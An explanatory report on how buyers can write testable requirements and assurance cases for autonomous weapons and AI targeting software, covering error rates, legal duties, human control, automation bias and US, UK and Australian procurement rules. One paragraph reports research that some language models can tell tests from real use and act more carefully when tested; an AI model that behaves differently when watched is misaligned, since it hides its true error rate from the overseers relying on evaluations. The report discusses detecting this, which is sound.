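An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The guidebook describes a common form in which engineers break a main claim into smaller claims and attach arguments and evidence to each.

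For the lorry-hunting drone, the main claim might be that it attacks protected vehicles in no more than one in 10,000 encounters. Engineers can split this into two claims. The first is that the classifier mistakes a protected vehicle for a target in no more than one in 100 encounters, and the second is that a separate monitor with its own sensor blocks at least 99 out of 100 of the resulting attacks. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one in 10,000. Each claim needs 299 trials without a failure, so about 600 trials replace nearly 30,000.

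This saving depends on the classifier and the monitor failing independently. If smoke or darkness blinds both sensors in 10% of the cases in which the classifier is wrong, the combined error rate is about one in 900, or 11 times the limit. Testers should therefore try the monitor on the cases that the classifier got wrong. Confidence also drops when the two claims are combined. If each has 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both are true is only 90%.

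According to the guidebook, assurance cases take a lot of time, can become hard to manage and make overall confidence difficult to calculate. They are still more useful to an official than a pile of test reports, because they show which claims have weak evidence. An assurance case can also be persuasive but wrong, so a buyer could pay an independent team to look for missing claims.

Task-based certification can reduce what has to be proved, for example by limiting the drone at first to open ground, with an operator approving each attack. This supervised use also produces evidence: 20 drones, each with 15 encounters a day, would have 30,000 encounters in 100 days. But someone has to establish independently what each object was. If the operator approves an attack on an ambulance that both the operator and the software took for a lorry, the attack may be recorded as a success.

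The guidebook also recommends plotting failures, such as incorrect decisions or loss of control, as the system improves. If successive versions make 40, 20 and 10 errors per 1,000 encounters, managers may predict five for the next one, which can help them judge whether the programme is likely to reach the allowed error rate before the money runs out. These predictions can't replace the final tests. The guidebook notes that most models used to make them don't account for changes in the environment, so moving the trials from desert to forest could make a prediction worthless.

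### When the system changes

Retraining can make earlier test results out of date. A classifier retrained on pictures of snow may get worse at recognising ambulances in sand. According to the manual, developers can get different models even by training repeatedly on the same data. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can change its behaviour too.

If a contractor updated the drone's software every month and the buyer repeated all 29,956 trials after each update, the buyer would need about 360,000 trials a year. It takes less work to run the old and new versions on the same 100,000 recorded encounters. If their answers differ in 40, people can examine those 40. This works less well for software that also steers the drone, because the new version might fly it somewhere else, where its sensors might record scenes that aren't in the recordings.

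The Department of Defense manual requires programmes to set criteria for when a fielded system must be tested again. It also calls for testers to help detect drift, a change in the data the system receives, and to support returning the system to an earlier version. A buyer could turn the retesting rule into a requirement: "After any change to the classifier, the system shall not attack without an operator's approval until testers have repeated the trials for protected vehicles." This would give the buyer a reason to pay for quick tests and the contractor a reason to avoid unnecessary changes.

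A program that summarises intelligence and recommends targets may be built on a language model, and researchers have found that some language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. If such a model is more careful during tests, its error rate will be lower there than in service, and more trials of the same kind won't correct the estimate. Testers can make tests look like ordinary work, for example by slipping cases with known answers into the material that officers send the program. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service. A simple classifier that only labels pictures doesn't have this problem.

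The manual covers AI-enabled software as well as autonomous vehicles, so it applies to some decision-support systems that the guidebook leaves out. But it concentrates on systems trained on labelled examples and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, the reward-based method used to train the AlphaDogfight programs. The department plans to extend the manual when test procedures for those systems mature.

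### Who oversees the tests?

The US armed services have their own test teams. DOT&E, which wrote the manual, sets policy and oversees the testing of major programmes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the order by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

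In a table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the testing office's authorised civilian posts add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. A letter from two members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), cites the same report for a figure of 126 posts before the cuts. By either count, the testing office had regained only some of its lost posts by January 2026.

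The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some had finished testing and others had merged or ended. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster route to fielding. Its staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some outside their expertise, which raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and it did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office missed.

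The order also ended the office's contractor support. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) had received notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. According to IDA's *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies*, its work for the office includes methods for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The work stoppage disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, according to GAO. These losses matter because the manual relies on specialists in AI and statistics to choose the tests and judge the results.

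Hegseth defended his wider changes to acquisition by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Getting a useful weapon to troops a year earlier may well save lives. But when testers run fewer trials, commanders know less about the weapon's error rate and may take on some of the risk without anyone having measured it.

The office has removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a department access card to see them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) gives an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. That danger is plausible, but removing the reports leaves university researchers and allied ministries with fewer real test results to work out what error rate a contractor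 can achieve.

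## Can legal duties and human judgement be written as requirements?

A drone can stay within its permitted error rate while the commander who uses it breaks the law. An error rate describes only the equipment, but the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law) applies to people's decisions and depends heavily on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, explain that commanders who do everything feasible to check a target have met their duty to verify it, even if civilians unexpectedly die. Commanders who attack based on the software's output, with no good reason to rely on it, have failed in that duty.

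Three duties matter most when someone plans an attack:

- Distinction: armed forces must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and must not aim attacks at civilians. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.
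- Precautions: planners must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm to a minimum, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. They must also give civilians an effective warning when circumstances permit.

According to Sari and Evans, words such as "feasible", "excessive" and "effective" are deliberately open to interpretation because the same rules have to work in very different battles. A tester would reject all three words in a specification because of that openness.

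### What a contract can fix

| Duty | What a requirement can fix | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Types of target, minimum confidence, emblems that block an attack | Whether this person is surrendering, or whether the enemy is using this house as a headquarters |
| Proportionality | Size of warhead, number of attacks, accuracy of the estimate of civilians nearby | Whether the expected harm is excessive for this particular advantage |
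| Precautions | Area, duration, age of the information, abort conditions | Whether another check is feasible now |

Distinction is easiest to specify when the target is an object that only armed forces use. A weapon that can attack only listed models of air-defence radar leaves little to decide about the target itself. Distinction is much harder to specify when the targets are people, because their status can change in seconds. A wounded soldier is a lawful target while still shooting, but not after he stops fighting. The legal test is whether a reasonable fighter in the same circumstances would think he had stopped. Sari and Evans warn that it may be unlawful to put software into service if it nominates people as targets but can't recognise such changes. They also think it should be relatively straightforward for software to detect whether civilians are present, which seems optimistic for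 a war in which many fighters wear ordinary clothes.

The required level of certainty is also hard to write as a single number. There is no agreement on whether "a high level of certainty" means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Under the law, a headquarters that chooses when to strike is also expected to be more certain than a patrol that returns fire in an ambush. A contract that required 0.98 everywhere could leave the patrol defenceless, while 0.72 would be too low for the headquarters. The buyer could instead require a threshold that commanders set for each mission, subject to a fixed minimum. Testers would also have to check that the software's confidence figures are accurate. The figures from the US Air Force's experimental targeting program were inaccurate.

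Proportionality is the hardest of the three to write as a requirement. Suppose a contract forbids any attack that the software predicts will kill more than two civilians. This limit would permit an attack that kills one civilian to destroy an empty lorry, which could be unlawful. It would also block an attack that could be lawful, such as one that kills three civilians to stop a battery from shelling a town. Sari and Evans conclude that nobody can reduce proportionality to a formula, because it involves weighing values that have no common measure.

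Software could still estimate how many civilians are nearby, which is a question of fact, and the commander would then weigh that estimate against the military advantage. With invented numbers, the requirement might read: "The system shall give a range for the number of civilians within 200 metres of the target. In trials, the true number shall fall within the range at least 95% of the time." The contract would also have to limit the width of the range, because otherwise a system could pass by always answering "between 0 and 1,000".

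Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate help with precautions, because the facts on which the commander relied are more likely to still be true when it attacks. Suppose a commander approves attacks on lorries in a valley at noon, after surveillance shows no civilians there. If the drone may search for four hours, it could fire on the basis of surveillance that is four hours old. The contract could require that the commander be able to set a boundary, a time limit and a maximum number of attacks. In this case, the commander might restrict the drone to the valley, 30 minutes and three attacks. The contract could also require the drone to abort if anyone new appears within 100 metres of the target. These requirements do not settle whether the noon surveillance was good enough, or whether the commander should have waited for a second flight.

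### "Appropriate" judgement and "meaningful" control

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* says that a campaign group called Article 36 popularised the rival phrase, "meaningful human control". The two phrases can imply different designs. Someone who launches a Harpy, which circles for hours searching for radars, has exercised judgement about the area and the likely targets. But if that person can't recall the weapon, many people would say that nobody controls it.

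Stumborg and colleagues, who compiled CNA's list of questions, object that nobody can measure either adjective. One reply is to specify the conditions that make judgement possible. Boardman and McNeish, who work at the UK's defence research laboratory, describe six dimensions of human control that a NATO team developed, each of which is a matter of degree. The requirements in this table are illustrations with invented numbers.

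| Dimension | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Rejecting a target shall take no more steps than approving it |
| Ability to change what the system does | The weapon shall break off its attack within 2 seconds of an abort command |
| Time to decide | The operator shall have at least 45 seconds between seeing a target and the last moment for a decision |
| Understanding of the situation | The display shall show a current image of the target and the age of the information about civilians |
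| Understanding of the system | The display shall show why the software chose the target and its tested error rate in the present conditions |
| Ability to predict the system | Trained operators shall correctly predict what the system will do in at least 18 out of 20 test situations |

A tester could check each of these requirements. If a system fails most of them, its operator has what diplomats call nominal human control. The operator is there mainly to satisfy a policy and can't influence the result, but may still take the blame.

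A ship's last defence against missiles has to react in less than 45 seconds, and an enemy may jam the link between a drone and its operator. Boardman and McNeish note that in such cases people may have to exercise control in advance, by setting boundaries, permitted actions and abort conditions. The requirements for time and information would then apply to the commander who sets those limits before launch.

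### Do the conditions produce judgement?

A system can meet every requirement in the table while its operators approve everything it recommends. Having time to think doesn't eliminate automation bias. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, so a 45-second requirement would have made no difference. A two-second abort command doesn't help an operator who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

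Accidents like this show that trained soldiers can accept a machine's mistake, but not how often they do. Inquiries examine launches that went wrong but usually not those that crews rightly refused, so testers have to plant errors to find the rate.

A test could work like this, again with invented numbers. Forty trained officers each review 100 possible targets, five of them wrong, under realistic time pressure. Half the officers see images, maps and the software's recommendation to attack, and the other half see only the images and maps. Each group therefore makes 100 decisions about wrong targets. If the group without the recommendation approves the attack in 10 of them and the group with it does so in 35, the recommendation has probably made the officers' judgement worse. Without the comparison, the 35 approvals could be due to poor images.

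The requirement could then read, "Trained officers who use the system shall reject at least 90% of planted wrong targets and approve at least 90% of correct ones." The test result would also show what share of the software's mistakes a person stops, which the buyer needs to work out the permitted error rate.

This is the best of the proxies, because it measures what people do with the time and information they get. It probably still overstates how many errors officers would catch in service. Five wrong targets in 100 will keep officers alert, but in service the software might be wrong once in 1,000 recommendations. An officer who has just approved 900 correct ones has good reason to expect the next to be correct. Testers could plant errors rarely, during long routine exercises, and see whether officers catch a smaller share, but this would take many more hours for each planted error.

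Careful checking is also slow. If software recommends 100 targets a day and an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one, the checks take over 33 hours, which is more than four officers can do in eight-hour shifts. Sari and Evans point out that manually reviewing every output slows targeting to human speed and puts the software's value in doubt. A buyer who pays for speed but provides only one officer has in effect decided that most targets will get little scrutiny. The requirements should therefore set a separate limit on the number of recommendations per officer per hour. The army has to meet that limit, since a contractor doesn't control staffing.

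Hofstetter and Verbovszky (2023), in *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"*, interviewed ten officers of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. All ten supported the use of AI and agreed that the military leader who uses it bears the responsibility. But they wanted quality standards and realistic training first, and they wanted to choose whether to use it. One officer asked for standards that state how often the AI must reach a given result in a given scenario, and with what probability of error. Ten officers can't represent the whole Bundeswehr, and what officers say about trust may differ from how they behave under pressure.

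### From values to features in a European fighter programme

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a French, German and Spanish project to combine crewed fighter jets with unmanned aircraft called remote carriers. In 2019, Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up a working group on the responsible use of FCAS technology. An early assessment, FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), applied a European Union expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI to eight planned uses of AI. According to a timeline in Grohs and Koch's *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS* (2023), the group held a workshop on IEEE 7000 in February 2021 and decided that April to build an Ethical AI Demonstrator.

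IEEE 7000 is a standard from an international engineers' institute for dealing with ethical concerns during design. Hofstetter and Verbovszky describe how it works, using the example of a retired anti-aircraft tank, the Gepard, that AI might convert into a robot:

1. The team defines the system and where people will use it. For the Gepard, it has to decide whether to include the sensors and the suppliers of outside data.
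2. The people whom the system affects work out which values are at stake. They consider the consequences of using it, the duties involved and the character it would encourage.
3. The team groups the answers under core values. For German officers one of these is human dignity, to which the protection of the crew and the ability to discriminate both contribute.
4. Engineers turn these qualities into technical or organisational features. Removing the three-person crew from the tank, for instance, protects the crew.

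The example also shows that a feature that serves one part of human dignity can make another part harder to achieve, because the crew that leaves the tank used to help decide what to shoot at. The standard's method should reveal this conflict, and it records which value each feature serves, but someone still has to choose how well the robot must distinguish a fighter jet from an airliner.

People also disagree about whether the standard suits weapons. Its drafters had mainly civilian technology in mind, and a vote on whether it could apply to defence was very close. Hofstetter and Verbovszky think it fully applies, though Hofstetter leads the work on values in a military AI project that uses it. Participants at a meeting of the FCAS working group heard reasons why it might not fully apply to their aircraft, according to FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting*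 (2023).

The demonstrator takes a more practical approach. Koch and Keisinger (2024), in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, describe a simulated mission against enemy air defences. The user operates the sensors of a remote carrier and has to find and identify enemy vehicles, once with AI support and once without. The AI highlights each vehicle on the screen, with its type and a level of certainty. The user can then open a confirmation dialogue, which

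- enlarges the image and marks the features that the AI recognised
- shows which sensor tipped the balance towards "hostile", and how confident the AI is in each sensor's evidence
- checks the target against the rules of engagement, as far as software can do this.

These are close to requirements for the information an operator must see. Koch and Keisinger, who work on the project, accept that the dialogue won't help if there are too many targets or too little time to open it.

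They also sorted legal rules by whether software could apply them. It can easily apply a ban on flying in a certain zone, and it can partly apply distinction if someone sets a threshold for classifying a person as a combatant. They give proportionality as an example of a rule it can't apply. Military reports already use words that stand for probability ranges: "possibly" for less than 30%, "likely" for 30–90% and "probable" for more than 90%. The "likely" range is far too wide for a decision to attack, because it puts a target at 31% in the same class as one at 89%.

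Koch and Keisinger's deeper worry is that a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. This is a fair worry, but any weapon, including a rifle fired by a soldier, will sometimes hit the wrong person. A 2% limit doesn't make attacks on civilians lawful. A commander who knows the limit knows how unreliable the software is, and may have to make further checks before each attack as a result.

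Koch and Keisinger described the demonstrator while engineers were still developing it, so their account covers its design but not how well users performed. The work had produced a set of display features and provisionally sorted the legal rules, but had not produced agreed thresholds. At the 2023 meeting, participants were still discussing whether the AI has to understand a rule or only comply with it. A requirement can cover only compliance, because testers can observe only what the software does. The comparison with and without AI would work very well as a test for automation bias if testers planted errors in the AI's output.

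### What a weapons reviewer needs

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the treaty but carries out its own reviews.

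For a rifle or a bomb, the reviewer mostly asks whether the weapon causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific target. An autonomous weapon does part of the targeting itself, so the reviewer must also ask whether commanders can use it while following the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. To answer that, the reviewer needs to know what the weapon will attack and where, how often it makes each kind of mistake in each condition, what it does outside those conditions, and what its operator can see and stop.

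Requirements can make the contractor produce this evidence, for example: "The contractor shall report the error rate for protected people and vehicles separately for each condition in the operating envelope, and shall supply the recordings of every failure." Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, propose keeping a record for each autonomous capability, such as navigation or facial recognition, from design to deployment. Their questions for testers of a system that recognises human targets include whether it can recognise that a person is wounded or surrendering, and whether a disguise can fool it. They also want testers to check how the capabilities affect one another, because an error in one can spread to the others.

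In Britain, the first legal review comes when the Ministry of Defence commits money to developing a weapon. Sari and Evans argue that this can be too late for AI, because companies now develop many systems with private money and sell them nearly finished. The treaty doesn't oblige a company to review a weapon it develops independently. If the ministry's lawyers find a problem, the ministry has to pay for a redesign, restrict the system's use or give it up. Sari and Evans want the ministry to decide what the law requires of each kind of system and tell companies early. The ministry's main publication on responsible AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and it tells developers to get their own legal advice.

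Some decision-support systems may not get a legal review at all. On Sari and Evans's reading, software that nominates targets for other units to attack, with no further decision in between, is probably a method of attack and needs a review. Software that only informs a commander's decision is not a method of attack, so it doesn't need one. This creates a bad incentive, because an office could avoid the review by adding an officer who approves every target in five seconds. A ministry can prevent this by requiring the same legal evidence for any software that recommends targets, however it is classified.

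### When a weapon learns in service

If a weapon's software keeps learning in the field, its behaviour may change in ways that matter legally, and states that conduct legal reviews generally treat a weapon changed in this way as a new one. If the contract requires the software to stay fixed between approved updates, the reviewer can examine each update before soldiers use it.

The buyer might want some learning, though. A gun that misses moving vehicles could learn to aim further ahead of them. It would then be better at a task the reviewer has already assessed, and this needn't increase the danger to civilians. But if it learned to wait until vehicles stop in traffic, because it hits more often then, it would be firing closer to civilians and the original review would no longer cover it. The contract could let the software adjust its aim but fix the minimum distance from civilians, the types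 of target and the confidence it needs before firing.

Each review would then have to cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could learn before the next review. Otherwise, soldiers could be using a weapon that behaves in ways nobody has examined. Twenty drones that learn separately could also become 20 different weapons within a month. Reviewing each of them at the front would be slow, so a buyer may prefer to collect their data, retrain one version at home and review that.

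### Does a specification enforce the law or replace it?

Supporters of detailed specification point out that the law of armed conflict does little to make companies design lawful systems, whereas a contract can. They can also cite a fictional case from a set of training cards that the UK's defence laboratory helped to produce. An AI system recommends an urgent strike and a commander orders it, but the system hasn't shown how uncertain its data are. The data on civilian movements turn out to be flawed, and the strike causes excessive harm. A requirement to display this uncertainty would have given the commander a reason to reconsider. Sari and Evans agree that systems must give people such information, but add that its absence doesn't excuse a commander who relied on the system without good reason.

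The opposing view is that only a person can determine whether an attack is lawful, and that a number in a contract will gradually replace that decision. Staff under pressure may treat a confidence of 0.9 as permission to fire. German soldiers must refuse an order that is plainly criminal, but software that applies a threshold can't refuse out of conscience. Sari and Evans don't accept that a person must make every determination. They argue that people may delegate factual and legal tasks to a machine where no rule forbids it, provided the machine performs them lawfully and people keep checking that it does.

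The objection is strong for proportionality, because no available number represents the legal test. It is much weaker for a boundary, a time limit or a maximum delay in obeying an abort command, because these limit what the weapon can do and leave the commander free to be stricter. The main danger is that people will misread the result. A buyer can reduce this danger by requiring the software to display "meets the mission's target criteria" and forbidding it to display "lawful target".

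## Do procurement rules make risk assessments count?

A programme office can have an excellent risk assessment and still sign a contract that doesn't reflect it. The assessment affects the purchase only if a rule requires someone to read it while the requirements can still change, and gives that person the power to change them or stop the purchase. The rules on this differ between the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and diplomats at the United Nations are still arguing about theirs.

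### Two approvals in the United States

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon system before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The head of research and engineering joins them for the first, and the head of acquisition for the second.

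The directive doesn't ask for a single document called a risk assessment, but the officials would struggle to make these checks without one:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | The safety measures are in place, and someone is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | There is a plan, and its standard reflects the harm an unintended engagement could do | Testers have assessed the system in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
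| Operators | The design allows them to exercise appropriate judgement | Demonstrations have shown that they can, and they have adequate training |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

If the officials think that a drone with a four-hour search time puts too many bystanders at risk, they can withhold approval until the programme changes the specification to 30 minutes. But they have no fixed figure to apply. The directive makes the head of research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The same official oversees the writing of concrete, testable requirements for every part of a weapon that doesn't use AI, and works with the department's chief AI officer on requirements that put the department's ethical principles into practice.

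Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, with the same restriction to equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include many jammers.

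A new system that defends a base against missiles, as Patriot does, would probably be exempt, even though Patriot shootdowns killed friendly aircrew in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and safety work under MIL-STD-882E. The directive also calls for programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, so a later investigator could check the reasoning.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's rules on testing.

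### What is changing in the US process

The military services used to send their main requirements documents to a joint council for approval. Under a 2025 memo that ordered this joint process closed, the council must stop approving most of these documents and instead rank the forces' most important operational problems. A new board matches money to those problems, and the services approve most of their own requirements. The first people outside the service who must consider an autonomous weapon's risks may therefore be the officials responsible for the first senior approval. By then, the engineers usually have a preliminary design.

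The directive doesn't yet reflect this reform. It still refers programmes to the closed process's manual for protection against cyberattacks. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo ordered an update of the directive. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg News story, adds that the department had 90 days to make the update. That deadline would have passed in early September 2026, but it is unclear whether the department has finished.

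Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Such an update could change which programmes need approval.

Decision-support systems are a particular problem. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the department revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. The new doctrine refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". An official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

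A stand-alone program that recommends targets is outside the directive today. If the forces later connect it to a weapon and let it start attacks while a person watches, the combination becomes an autonomous weapon system and will generally need both approvals. But the buyer will have written the program's requirements when an officer was still supposed to catch its mistakes. A buyer who expects this change could write stricter requirements at the start, or forbid the connection until someone has repeated the risk assessment.

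### The United Kingdom starts earlier

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers more systems than the American one. It applies to weapons and to software that suggests plans or recognises objects in surveillance images, but not to common office tools if their output carries little risk. Staff must apply its rules from the start of any programme whose requirements lead to the use of AI, when they must also get legal advice.

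Staff have to weigh the risks of AI against those of existing technology. If they rate an AI component's risk as major or higher, they should record why they chose AI anyway, and managers at the appropriate level should agree. A risk assessment can therefore lead staff to drop AI from the design. For example, if a base needs a warning of approaching vehicles, a radar with fixed rules might work as well as a learned classifier and be much easier to test.

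The owner of each risk must judge whether the evidence about that risk is adequate throughout the system's life. For software that advises an operator, staff should also identify other sources of information to help them understand how much influence the software has. A requirements writer could turn this into "The display shall show at least one image or report that the program did not use in making its recommendation."

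The directive allows exceptions because some of its rules may be impossible to follow for some kinds of AI. In these cases, staff must assess and manage the additional risk. This is reasonable, but it means a risk assessment can also help a programme relax a requirement. Whoever approves the exception needs to know enough about AI to challenge it.

The UK Ministry of Defence may have too few people who can judge suppliers' claims about AI. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on whether the ministry can buy AI safely at the speed it wants, cites a parliamentary inquiry that found AI experts had little influence over purchasing decisions. An untrained buyer may accept a supplier's report of 99% accuracy without asking how many of the test objects were targets.

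The shortage matters more now because the ministry has less time. In April 2026 it opened a three-month route for software, AI and ready-made products. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years, but that figure includes large equipment, so the two aren't directly comparable.

CSIS recommends basic AI training for all procurement officers, deeper training for those who manage risky purchases, and temporary posts for specialists from universities and companies. The ministry would have to keep the company specialists away from bids by their own employers. The brief is based mainly on policy documents and earlier research, and includes no count of contracts that have gone wrong because buyers lacked expertise.

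### Australia and systems that keep learning

Australia's policy on responsible AI in defence makes traceability a requirement in itself. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) quotes the policy's rule that the relationship between an AI's inputs and outputs "must be traceable". The policy also holds individual officials accountable for what AI-enabled functions do.

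The article objects that these rules will keep out jammers that learn in the field. When such a jammer detects an unfamiliar drone signal, it tries a response and improves with each encounter. Nobody can trace its decisions through billions of learned values, and officials who are personally accountable will avoid buying something they can't predict. The article suggests that officials should answer for how rigorously they tested and supervised the system. Its author works for a company that develops these jammers, so he has an interest in looser rules.

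The objection is persuasive if "traceable" means a full explanation of every decision, but weaker if a record is enough. A contract could require the jammer to log each signal it receives, what it transmits and which software version is running. An investigator could then work out what happened, even if not exactly why.

The article describes the policy's approach as risk-based and proportionate, but objects that a jammer faces the same acquisition rules as a lethal autonomous weapon. If that is right, a finding of low risk doesn't yet lead to lighter requirements. The US directive, by contrast, exempts many non-lethal systems from senior approval. It is less clear from this debate when Australian officials must assess a system's risks, or who can change a requirement as a result.

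### A principle without an inspector

In 2019, the countries that are party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons from the treaty's expert group. One is that risk assessments and measures to reduce risk should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of new weapons technology. No international body reads the assessments, so the principle affects a requirement only if a government puts it into its own rules.

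Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that by 2026 the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be legally binding. The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without settling that question. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group has two more years to develop the text and recommend its legal form.

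Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any one country can block a deal because the treaty's members decide by consensus, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report on WFTV.

A ministry that signs a contract in 2027 has no new international limits to include, but its weapon may still be in service when some are adopted. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. A cautious buyer could require software that lets the government stop the weapon from attacking whole classes of target, such as people, without a redesign.

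### Getting a policy into a contract

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examine whether countries keep their commitments on responsible AI when they buy faster. Their main cases are Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom, which they don't claim are typical. They used public documents, interviews and a closed workshop.

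It is hard to tell how governments apply their commitments on responsible AI when they speed up procurement. US policies, for instance, give only general guidance. In 2023 the US defence department set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but public documents don't explain how full legal, safety and ethical reviews fit into that schedule.

Goussac and Boulanin conclude that governments must be able to question whether they need an AI system at all, test suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. They want this work to begin when officials write the requirements, because safeguards may be hard to add later. They also want governments to publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test procedures. Publishing exact error rates could help an enemy, but a ministry could publish the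 method and give the figures only to bidders with security clearance.

The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), an article by a lawyer at a defence technology company, explains how buyers could use these expectations to compare bids. Compliance with the law of armed conflict would be mandatory. Buyers would assess it against verifiable criteria and reject any product that failed. Qualities such as robustness and explainability would earn extra points, giving companies a commercial reason to invest in them.

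The points system lets a bidder make up for poor robustness with a low price. Suppose price is worth 50 points, performance 30 and robustness 20. Company A scores 45, 28 and 5, for a total of 78. Company B scores 35, 25 and 17, for a total of 77. Company A wins, although its system fails easily outside normal conditions. If the risk assessment shows that such failures could kill people, the buyer should set a minimum score for robustness as well as awarding points for it.

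A directive from Britain's Ministry of Defence requires staff to monitor an AI system's performance "at an appropriate rate", but CSIS found that this duty doesn't yet translate into concrete contract terms. The standard terms on intellectual property were written for patents and technical drawings, and don't properly cover training data or a model's learned parameters. If a drone passed every test but became less accurate six months after delivery, the ministry might have no right to the data it needs to find out why.

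### The dispute over speed

Some officials think detailed requirements create risks of their own. The Strategist reports that in February 2026 the US Army stopped writing detailed specifications for electronic warfare and instead published a "characteristic of need", which describes a problem and invites companies to propose solutions. The reasoning is that a jammer built to match a two-year-old list of enemy signals may be useless on delivery. Ukraine's experience supports this, since Goussac and Boulanin report that an advantage from AI can disappear within months.

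Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created in September 2026, is meant to lead to a separate US command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the office in charge will coordinate requirements with the armed services and try out a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Defense Department expands.

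Combat can show whether a drone destroys enemy lorries, but it is weaker evidence of how often the drone attacks the wrong vehicle, because troops may never learn what it hit ten kilometres away. If combat performance decides which companies get more money, the department also needs to record mistakes and count them against the product.

In another memo, on defences against drones, Hegseth tells officials to treat delay as a risk. Suppose enemy drones attack a base twice a month and a new jammer would stop half of the attacks. Six attacks that the jammer could have stopped would get through during a six-month review. Officials have to weigh those attacks against the danger that a hastily approved jammer will interfere with aircraft landing nearby.

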